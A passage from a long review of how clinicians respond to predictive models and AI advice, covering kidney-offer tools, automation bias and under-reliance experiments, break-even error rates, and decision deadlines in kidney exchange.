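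It is harder to say whether the nephrologists were right to respond as they did. The model's C-statistic was 0.63, which means that, given one patient who has a bad outcome and one who does not, it assigns the first a higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Schutter and colleagues report that no similar model had done better, but they warn against giving this one too much weight in a decision. Its developers could train it only on transplanted kidneys, so it may be less reliable for the kidneys clinicians are most inclined to refuse.

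The participants had received the C-statistic and an explanation of it. Even so, the number who would accept the kidney in case 6 fell by a third after the model gave a risk of 55%. The nephrologists' median certainty in their decisions also rose slightly, from 75% to 79%. The survey did not compare their answers with what happened to the patients, so nobody knows whether the extra certainty was justified.

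### Forecasts of what waiting would bring

A clinician who refuses a kidney is betting that a better one will arrive before the patient becomes too ill. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance*, McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues (2023) tested whether forecasts would help clinicians make this decision. They showed 53 transplant professionals simulated offers, some versions of which included the predicted time until a better offer and the patient's predicted risk of death.

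The forecasts increased agreement between participants and made them more confident. Both were higher when the screen presented the risk as a loss, such as a 10% chance of dying, than when it presented the same risk as a gain, such as a 90% chance of surviving. A graph comparing the patient's survival after accepting and after refusing helped participants decide faster but did not affect what they decided.

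The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (2023), a set of slides by the developers of the forecasts, gives a more favourable account. It credits the waiting-time forecast and the graph with reducing errors in difficult acceptances and easier refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the graph did not affect decisions, unless the waiting-time forecast accounted for the reduction. The claim also depends on how the developers defined an error, since the patients were simulated and had no real outcomes.

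According to the slides, fewer than half of the participants were surgeons or nephrologists, and 25 were coordinators or administrators. Coordinators often screen offers before a surgeon sees them, so their responses are relevant, but the results may not describe how surgeons make the final decision.

### The American offer tool

UNOS and the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services then added similar forecasts to the software that delivers deceased-donor offers to American hospitals. UNOS describes two statistical models. One predicts how long the patient will wait for another offer of a good kidney, based on factors such as blood group, sensitisation, time on dialysis and place in the current match run. The other predicts the patient's chance of dying before that offer arrives, using factors such as age, time on dialysis and diabetes.

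Fifteen transplant programmes tried the tool in 2022. Their acceptance rate for offers viewed in the mobile version of the software rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, according to UNOS's *Predictive analytics*.

The developers also matched each programme that had the tool with one that did not, based on location, number of transplants and the racial diversity of the waiting list. Acceptance rose in the programmes with the tool but not in the others, according to minutes of an OPTN kidney committee meeting (OPTN, 2023). UNOS says a risk-adjusted comparison of the two groups also found a benefit, but a published version with figures is hard to find.

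This is better evidence than the before-and-after figures alone, because a national trend would have affected both groups. But the programmes that took part were not selected at random, and may have been keener to accept more kidneys. Taking part in a study can also prompt hospitals to rethink their criteria. In *Enhancing Kidney Allograft Decision Making*, Mansy, Case and colleagues gave simulated offers to clinicians at one hospital and later reassessed them. Acceptances rose by about 27%, which the researchers thought was probably due to an intense discussion of the hospital's criteria.

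UNOS researchers found that, across all organ types, hospitals later decline about 70% of the offers they provisionally accept. A tool could therefore increase provisional acceptances without a matching increase in transplants.

#### Which way the forecasts push

The tool compares the current offer with a future kidney that scores below 30% or below 50% on the kidney donor profile index, where lower is better. The chair of OPTN's kidney committee objected that clinicians want to know when the next reasonable offer will come, but the wait for an excellent one looks much longer. A clinician might accept a mediocre kidney because the next excellent one is three years away, even though a slightly better one would probably have arrived within months.

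An error in the forecast could instead increase refusals. At a data committee meeting soon after the national launch in January 2023, a member warned that the predicted waits might be "way too optimistic" and could lead to more refusals (OPTN, 2023). The developers revised the model in December 2023, using each hospital's past offer rates. UNOS's *Now available* (2024) reports that the revision made predicted waits longer for most offers and closer to actual waits. For most of 2023, then, clinicians across the country were probably seeing predicted waits that were too short. Comparing refusals before and after the revision would be a good test of how much clinicians rely on the forecasts, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

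The same committee meeting shows the value of inspecting a model. One member noticed that the predicted risk of death rose when a patient's albumin, a protein in the blood, was above a certain level. The member had expected low albumin to be the danger sign, and the developers' representative agreed to look into it. The member could raise the question only because the developers had disclosed how the model used albumin, which the final percentage alone would not have revealed.

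*Predicting the future to help patients today*, a promotional piece from UNOS, includes accounts from two users of the tool. Glyn Morgan, a surgeon in Connecticut, uses the forecasts when deciding whether to wait for a better kidney. Jacob Mansy, a physician assistant in California, finds them most useful for lower-quality kidneys and older patients. His team hesitated over a kidney from the other side of the country and accepted it partly because the forecast suggested that refusing might delay the patient's transplant by six months to a year or more. Both men use the tool to learn about the alternative to the kidney on offer, because they can't judge that alternative from the donor's record.

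### A score that contained no new information

The largest study of a displayed score concerns the kidney donor profile index, which OPTN began showing with every offer on 26 March 2012. The index combines ten donor characteristics that clinicians could already see. Stubblefield (2024), in *Information Processing*, therefore used the change as a natural experiment, with data on 28 million offers made over five years. If clinicians behaved differently afterwards, the index had influenced them, since the underlying facts were the same.

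The formula allows comparisons that are hard to make by intuition. Stubblefield, for example, compares a donor who has high blood pressure with one who is five years older but has normal blood pressure. High blood pressure adds 0.126 to the risk score, and each year of age adds 0.0128 up to age 50 and 0.0235 after that. Five years therefore add between 0.064 and 0.118, so the older donor has a slightly lower risk score.

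Once the index appeared on the screen, clinicians became more likely to accept kidneys with good scores relative to those with poor scores, and it took more offers before a hospital accepted a low-quality kidney. The developers had not originally intended the index to decide individual offers, but it appeared near the top of the donor's record, just after age.

Some doctors had feared that labeling kidneys with poor scores would cause hospitals to waste usable ones. Stubblefield found that the share of low-quality kidneys that went unused did not rise relative to the share of high-quality ones. However, two of the three earlier studies he cites found signs of this labeling effect. His study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in transplantation around the same time could have contributed to the results.

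Clinicians refused low-quality kidneys more often without wasting more of them, probably because the kidneys went to patients further down the list. Between 2007 and 2012, hospitals received an average of 229 offers for each kidney recovered, so one more refusal usually delayed the kidney's placement rather than causing its loss.

### An accurate prediction that doctors seldom opened

The models described so far are fairly simple, but the PRIMA-AI trial tested one that uses machine learning. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) studied 76 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, chosen at random, doctors could see a predicted risk that the kidney would fail within a year. The model combined about 300 pieces of information through many small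 decision trees, and the screen listed five factors behind each prediction.

The researchers hoped the predictions would prompt doctors to discuss what would happen if the kidney failed, such as a return to dialysis or another transplant. Over 12 months, 14 of the 36 patients in the prediction group (39%) recalled such a conversation, compared with 16 of the 40 other patients (40%). The groups also did not differ significantly in how patients experienced decisions, in their distress or in their medical outcomes.

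The main problem was that doctors rarely looked at the predictions. One reported using the tool at every visit, and the rest at 30% of visits or fewer. They said that they lacked time, the score was in a separate tab, the tool gave no alerts, and a high risk had no immediate consequence for treatment. Some saw no need for it. The model relied most on the time since transplantation, the number of transplants and two standard measures of kidney function, so it may often have confirmed what the doctors already knew. Inaccuracy was not the problem. The model scored 0.92 on the scale on which the Dutch model scored 0.63, although the 0.92 is imprecise because only ten transplants failed during the trial.

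The trial can't rule out a moderate effect. It recruited 76 of the planned 122 patients. The researchers also expected only 10% to 15% of the comparison group to have the conversation, but 40% did, which left less room for improvement. Still, even accurate predictions can't help doctors who don't open them. Osmanodja and colleagues contrast their result with that of a cancer trial by Manz and colleagues, in which doctors also received weekly emails, lists of high-risk patients and text reminders. That combination increased conversations about serious illness.

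Together with the Dutch survey, the trial suggests that how a prediction is presented can matter more than its accuracy. Some nephrologists in the survey followed a mediocre prediction that they had to look at before answering again, whereas the doctors in Berlin could ignore a much better one.

### What patients and clinicians want from such tools

Before the Berlin predictions went into use, researchers interviewed 36 of the patients, 21 of them together with a relative or other supporter. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues report that participants saw AI as a way to catch risks that a doctor might miss, but wanted the doctor to make the final decision. Most (78%) worried that AI would make their care less personal. Few understood how the system worked, and many wanted a simple leaflet about it.

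One patient said that if a doctor prescribed a drug despite an AI warning, the mistake would be a human error. That view assumes the warning is right. A doctor who expects patients to think this way may find it harder to override AI advice, even with good reason.

In interviews at a British transplant clinic, 10 clinicians and 14 kidney recipients also welcomed the idea of AI support. They liked the thought of graphs to help patients understand their likely survival and waiting time, and stressed that people would have to trust the software. But interviews are a weak guide to what people will do. The Berlin patients expected their doctors to benefit from the predictions, but most of those doctors hardly used them.

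### What carries over to kidney exchange

None of this research tests fully opaque advice. The Dutch model has a public calculator, the donor index has a published formula, and the tools in Berlin and the United States disclose at least some of their inputs. Clinicians reviewing an offer at night may not have time to use that information, but they know somebody could check it. They might trust a hidden method less or not notice the difference.

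Predictions of kidney quality would probably have less influence on match offers than on deceased-donor offers, because living donors' kidneys vary less and clinicians have more time to check them. A display that only speeds up decisions, like McCulloh and colleagues' survival graph, would also be less useful. The forecast of what the patient would get by waiting is more relevant, but it would need a different model. A patient's next chance in an exchange depends on who joins the pool and, in Britain, comes only at the next quarterly match run. The waiting-time forecasts that Durvasula and colleagues tested for kidney exchange were not very accurate.

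Small changes in acceptance would have larger effects in an exchange, because every hospital in a cycle must accept. At the American pilot programme's acceptance rate of 53%, all three hospitals in a three-way cycle would accept 14.9% of the time if they decided independently. If a forecast raised acceptance by 2.9 percentage points, as in the trial of the American offer tool, all three would accept 17.5% of the time, and about 17% more cycles would pass this stage. If the forecast were too optimistic about waiting and lowered acceptance by the same amount, all three would accept only 12.6% of the time.

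Even accurate advice can reduce the number of transplants. If a forecast correctly shows that a patient is likely to get a better kidney in the next match run, and the doctor refuses the current one, that patient benefits but the other two patients in a three-way cycle lose their transplants. The American tool shows only the consequences for the patient receiving the offer. That makes sense for deceased-donor kidneys, which can go to someone else, but a similar tool for kidney exchange would omit most of the harm a refusal can do. Nobody seems to have tested whether clinicians would decide differently if the tool also showed how many other transplants depended on their answer.

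The inconsistency of individual clinicians also limits how well software can predict refusals. Suppose a clinician accepts an offer with probability $p$ each time it appears. Two answers to that offer will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 20% when $p$ is about 0.89 or 0.11. At either value, even a model given the exact value of $p$ would be wrong about 11% of the time. Clinicians may be more consistent on match offers, because they have more time and can consult colleagues, but researchers would need to repeat the UNOS experiment with match offers to find out.

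Hospitals could instead show clinicians predictions during pre-screening. In the offers that Booker and colleagues studied, pre-screening mainly reduced refusals due to concerns about the donor, and a prediction about the kidney could address some of the same concerns. If a clinician ruled out a donor at that stage because of the prediction, the software could look for another exchange before anyone received an offer.

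## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The Dutch survey and the Berlin trial could not show how often doctors were wrong to follow or ignore a prediction, because nobody knew the right decision for each patient. Researchers in other fields of medicine can count such mistakes, because they use cases with a known answer.

### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as refusing a good kidney because the software gave it a poor score. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, such as overlooking a donor's past cancer that the score did not account for.

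Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about the dangerous drug for three patients, warned only about a safe drug for three others, and gave no warnings for the last three.

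| Software | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students working without software missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so the wrong alerts account for only 28.7 points of the 77.8% miss rate, but they account for almost all the errors of commission. The researchers had told the students to check every alert in a drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself.

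An experiment can overstate automation bias if it doesn't test how participants answer without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

### How often advice can be wrong and still help

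Suppose the advice is right in a share $p$ of cases. Right advice raises the clinician's chance of a correct decision by $g$, and wrong advice lowers it by $l$. The net effect is

$$pg - (1-p)l.$$

The advice makes no difference overall when the two terms are equal. If $e = 1-p$ is the error rate of the advice, that happens when $(1-e)g = el$, which gives a break-even error rate of

$$e^* = \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

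In the prescribing experiment, adding the two columns of the table gives 0.565 errors per patient with no alerts, 0.136 with correct alerts and 1.421 with wrong ones. Correct alerts prevent 0.429 errors per patient ($g$) and wrong alerts cause 0.856 ($l$), so the break-even error rate is 0.429/(0.429 + 0.856), or 33%. Software that was wrong for a fifth of patients would have reduced errors overall, but the software in the experiment was wrong for half of them and increased errors.

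The break-even error rate depends on which mistakes are counted. Missing a dangerous drug is usually worse than leaving out a safe one, and counting only missed dangerous drugs raises the rate to 59%.

Suppose a clinician follows every recommendation and would be right in a share $a$ of cases without help. If the cases with right advice and the cases with wrong advice are equally hard, right advice can add $1-a$ to the clinician's accuracy and wrong advice can take away $a$. The break-even error rate is then $1-a$, the clinician's own error rate, so following every recommendation improves accuracy only when the software is wrong less often than the clinician. A clinician who can spot bad advice can benefit from less accurate software, because the loss from wrong advice, $l$, shrinks while the gain from right advice, $g$, stays the same.

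### Early evidence of over-reliance

Researchers worried about automation bias in medicine long before current AI. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on health care. Most of the research found that people performed better overall with decision support, but it often overlooked the new errors the software introduced. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) still described the effect of inaccurate advice on clinicians as relatively little known. In an experiment that Lyell and colleagues cite, Goddard's group found that some general practitioners changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one after receiving wrong advice.

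*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on AI. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

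| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best but still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well they would have done without one. Their accuracy was 36.8 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, this difference is the gain from right advice, $g$, plus the harm from wrong advice, $l$. If the radiologists would have rated 80% correctly without help, nearly all of the difference is harm from wrong advice, and the break-even error rate is only 6%. If they would have rated 70% correctly, the break-even rate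 is 33%.

In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of AI systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Results are much better in real screening programmes. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.0. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Some radiologists with AI may well have followed wrong suggestions, but the benefit of the right ones was larger.

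Sánchez also describes a small study of omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. Among the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without it and 39% with it. Readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly when the AI had not flagged them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so such misses would be rarer in practice.

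### Wrong advice from language models

A mammogram reader can look again at the area the software marked. Advice from a language model is harder to check because it often comes as a complete, fluent argument for a diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

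Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. Physicians' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free suggestions and 76.1% of the time with flawed ones.

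The trial shows that wrong suggestions worsened the performance of trained physicians, even though they were free to ignore them. As Sánchez points out, it had no group without training, so the training may still have helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't calculate a break-even error rate from it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but this affects $p$ more than it affects how people respond to a mistake.

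In the most recent experiment, reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each answered 21 short cases. A language model had written a recommendation for every case, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. After each answer, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points, so they had repeated chances to notice that the advice was poor.

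They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16.5%), although this includes some cases where they gave no answer. Overall, they judged 66% of the recommendations correctly. Rejecting everything would have scored 52%, so they had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

The participants never gave a diagnosis of their own, so some who accepted a wrong recommendation may not have known the right answer, rather than deferring to the machine. The researchers also recruited through a paid online panel and did not check professional licences.

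### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, avoided that ambiguity by recording an unaided answer first. In the study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

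| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

Wrong advice led the dermatologists to abandon a correct answer 82 times, while they kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,245 times. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. If they had followed the AI every time, it would have been 79%.

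In this experiment, under-reliance led to far more errors than automation bias. The figure of 1,245 is somewhat too high, because the study counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, and some of the dermatologists who gave them were undecided rather than resistant to the advice.

The gain was so small because the AI's error rate of 21% was not far below the break-even rate. Right advice improved accuracy by 3.1 points (a net 133 of 4,237 cases) and wrong advice reduced it by 7.1 points (79 of 1,115), so the formula gives a break-even error rate of 31%. If each mistake that the advice caused did twice as much harm as each one it prevented, the break-even rate would fall to 18%, and the same AI would do more harm than good. That could happen if wrong advice mostly led dermatologists to miss cancers and right advice mostly prevented needless biopsies.

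The dermatologists' first answers also change how to interpret the other experiments. When the advice was wrong, 56% of the dermatologists' final answers were wrong too, about the same as for the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment and slightly worse than for the nurses. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the advice. Without the first answers, Küper's results would have looked like strong automation bias.

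Differences in procedure may explain part of the contrast. People who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, while the radiologists could already see the suggestion when they gave their ratings. A hospital that displayed a prediction at the top of a donor's record would be closer to the mammography experiment.

### Other signs of under-reliance

Radiologists also reject correct advice. In the mammography experiment, they chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms on which the advice was correct. The scale has several categories, so some of these errors were probably minor disagreements between neighbouring categories. In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn about both automation bias and this tendency to reject advice, which they call algorithmic aversion. They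 note that recent studies question the common assumption that a radiologist and an AI will correct each other's errors.

Physicians seem to waste good advice from language models too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4.

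### What makes clinicians follow or reject advice

#### Expertise

Less experienced clinicians are easier to sway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers correctly called 63% of those scans unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

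Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar pattern among 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers who looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 33% of the time, and qualified radiographers said they had done so 19% of the time.

| | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Break-even error rate |
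|---|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points | 58% |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points | 77% |

These break-even rates are high. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations but still improved accuracy overall. The participants had a lot to gain because they were right only 52% of the time on their own, little better than guessing. Many of them viewed the images on a phone. Each person saw only three examinations, so the estimated difference between the two groups is imprecise.

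Experts who resist wrong advice do not necessarily use AI better, because they may also resist right advice. In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists were more likely to keep their own answer when the AI disagreed, both when their answer was correct and when the AI's was. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that was not significant.

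An older analysis suggests that the best clinicians may have the most to lose. Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without an early kind of detection software. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports that, with the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the formula, since someone who is nearly always right gains little from right advice.

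#### Confidence

There is only weak evidence that clinicians who are sure of their answer ignore advice. Küper treated a first rating near either end of the scale as a confident one, and found that confidence did not change how strongly trust in the AI predicted reliance on it. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants with more general self-confidence distinguished more sharply between right and wrong recommendations when they rated their trust. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis for later studies, because they had few participants and tested many combinations.

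Advice can also raise confidence without improving the decision. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Residents who changed a rating gave several reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The Dutch nephrologists' slight rise in certainty may reflect the same kind of reassurance.

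#### Earlier errors

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a mistake in a system that has usually been reliable. As software improves, errors therefore become rarer, but each one is more likely to go unnoticed.

Seeing errors makes people slightly more cautious. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants who gave one recommendation a high trust rating tended to give the next one a high rating too. Recent experience may carry over, or some people may just always give high ratings. Over the whole session, trust declined in one of the two sets of cases and held steady in the other, although both contained the same number of errors.

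#### Plausibility

Clinicians can often sense that advice is wrong. Before learning the answer, participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in correct ones. The gap was smaller for cases they found difficult, where they most needed to notice an error.

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias mainly in tasks where the advice was hard to verify. But easy verification is not enough to prevent it, as the students with the drug reference showed. Making the prescribing task more complex did not increase the students' errors.

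The source of the advice may matter less than its content. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians the same inaccurate advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice from any source that seems knowledgeable.

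### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Hospitals that introduce AI often survey their staff about whether they trust it, but the answers are weak predictors of what staff will do. In Küper's study, trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the AI's rating. In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants' trust in AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 over the course of the study, even though the AI had made them more accurate.

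The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them, although the trust score included a question about how likely they were to act on the recommendation. They may have doubted a recommendation but had no better idea. A forced choice between accepting and rejecting also prevents clinicians from asking for another test, as they often would when in doubt.

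Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its advice when it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong. Raising trust is therefore not a sensible aim in itself. The important measure is the difference between how often they do each, which a survey about trust does not capture.

### Which error is likelier for a match offer

None of these experiments involved a living donor, so they are better evidence about which conditions favour each error than about how often it would occur in a kidney exchange.

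When a prediction concerns the donor's kidney, clinicians are probably more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Transplant clinicians are experts with days to decide, detailed test results and a view they formed before the offer arrived. Their situation is closer to the dermatologists' than to the nurses'. The Dutch nephrologists kept most of their decisions even though they had less information about their donors.

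When the advice is a forecast of what the patient would get by waiting, clinicians are more likely to follow a wrong forecast than to reject a right one. They would have little evidence for doubting it, because they cannot examine a future donor and few of them see enough match runs to develop a reliable sense of a patient's chances.

The harm from an omission error depends on what else could catch the problem. If clinicians assume that the software has dealt with antibodies, the crossmatch will still reveal most mistakes before surgery. There is no equivalent test if a good score leads the patient's team to skim the donor's medical history and miss a detail, although the donor's own hospital will also have studied that history.

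Feedback would correct these errors slowly, if at all. The nurses learned the right answer within seconds and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A transplant clinician may retire before finding out whether a kidney lasted the eleven years a model predicted. One clinician can also learn little from early failures. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of kidneys will fail within a year and the true figure is 10%. A clinician who accepts 20 match offers in a year, which would be a very large number, would expect one failure based on the model's prediction and has a 39% chance of seeing no more than that.

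A poor model can therefore stay in use for a long time. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays eventually found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time had not recognised how poorly the model performed, even though sepsis becomes apparent within days.

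The feedback that transplant clinicians do get is also one-sided. They find out when a kidney they accepted fails, but not when one they refused would have worked, because their patient never receives it. A clinician who learns only from failures will tend to become more cautious, and so more willing to act on an unfavourable prediction than on a favourable one.

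## Deciding under time pressure

How often clinicians follow wrong advice or reject correct advice may depend on how long they have to check it. They have days for most match offers. Since February 2023, according to OPTN, American hospitals have had 10 business days, down from 15, to report the crossmatch and give a final answer.

### How long clinicians have

The limits for deceased-donor offers are much tighter. OPTN (2017) announced the change that introduced them, and a briefing paper, OPTN (2023), confirms that hospitals still had an hour to decline an offer or enter a provisional yes.

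| Decision in the United States | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Match offer: preliminary answer | 2 business days |
| Match offer: crossmatch result and final answer | 10 business days |
| Match offer: agreement on a surgery date | 15 business days |
| Deceased-donor offer: provisional answer | 1 hour |
| Deceased-donor offer: final answer, patient first in line from the start | 1 hour |
| Deceased-donor offer: final answer, patient has moved up to first | 30 minutes |

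The hospital has one hour to give a final answer, starting once it has the required information about the donor and knows that its patient is first in line (UNOS, 2018). If the hospital doesn't answer in time, the organisation placing the kidney can offer it to the next patient's hospital.

A hospital that needs more time for a match offer can request an extension, which is granted unless another hospital in the exchange objects within two business days. If a hospital misses a deadline without an extension, the exchange ends. A working group had recommended allowing only one business day for the preliminary answer (OPTN, 2022), but the final policy kept two.

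A long deadline does not guarantee a careful review. A doctor with two weeks to answer may still read the donor's file in ten minutes between clinics.

### A surgeon woken at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg took their night-time example from a real surgeon. A call woke him at 3 a.m. with the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, and no time to read their charts.

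The surgeon could not have inspected a model of his own judgement, like the one Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose, during the call. He could have tested it beforehand by comparing its predictions with his considered answers to new cases. But at 3 a.m. he still could not have known whether the model had the right facts about his patients, because he had not read the charts himself.

A tired surgeon may not defer more readily to software. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) reports a simulated control-room task in which participants who had been awake for more than 20 hours were more careful with a decision aid, and less prone to automation bias, than they were during the day. But they did worse on a secondary task, and their performance was more likely to suffer when they had to work without the aid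 again. Someone woken suddenly may behave differently from someone who has been awake all day.

Simulated offers usually leave out the time limit. UNOS's *Using behavioral research to test and improve kidney transplant decision making* describes a study in which 68 doctors had three weeks to answer 20 simulated deceased-donor offers. They accepted more often in the early morning than in the afternoon or at night. But they could choose when to answer, so the doctors who answered early may have been more willing to accept at any hour.

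### Where an exchange becomes urgent

An early refusal seldom forces anyone to hurry. Under an older manual, UNOS (2017), the American programme ended an exchange after one refusal but could occasionally repair it. Hospitals in a repaired exchange responded much as they would to a new offer. The programme also ran the matching software every Monday, and sometimes again later in the week after an exchange had failed.

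A positive crossmatch shortly before surgery leaves less time to find another donor. Patients can develop new antibodies after the first crossmatch, so laboratories test again. The National Kidney Registry announced that from 10 August 2026 it would do the final crossmatch within seven days of surgery, according to the laboratory magazine CLP. If it is positive, the hospitals have at most a week before the planned date. The registry made the change alongside a new federal rule on infection tests. HRSA now requires living donors to have HIV and West Nile virus tests no more than seven days before surgery; the limits were previously 28 and 14 days. So an unexpected infection result can also come in the final week.

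On the day of surgery, clinicians may have only hours to decide. The UNOS manual told hospitals to plan which blood samples they would need in case of a last-minute crossmatch. Donor coordinators also had to confirm that every donor was ready before anyone received an anaesthetic, to reduce the risk of one donor's operation starting after another had been cancelled. Once a kidney was out, the donor's surgeon phoned the patient's surgeon to describe its condition. A refusal at that point means finding another patient before the kidney deteriorates. Such refusals were rare in the chains that Cowan and colleagues reviewed.

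A donor's withdrawal is urgent if it comes the day before surgery, because several hospitals may have to cancel operations. A bridge donor's withdrawal between match runs is less urgent because no hospital has yet planned the next operation. OPTN lets bridge donors decide how long they are willing to wait, and they can change their minds.

#### Chains that begin with a deceased donor

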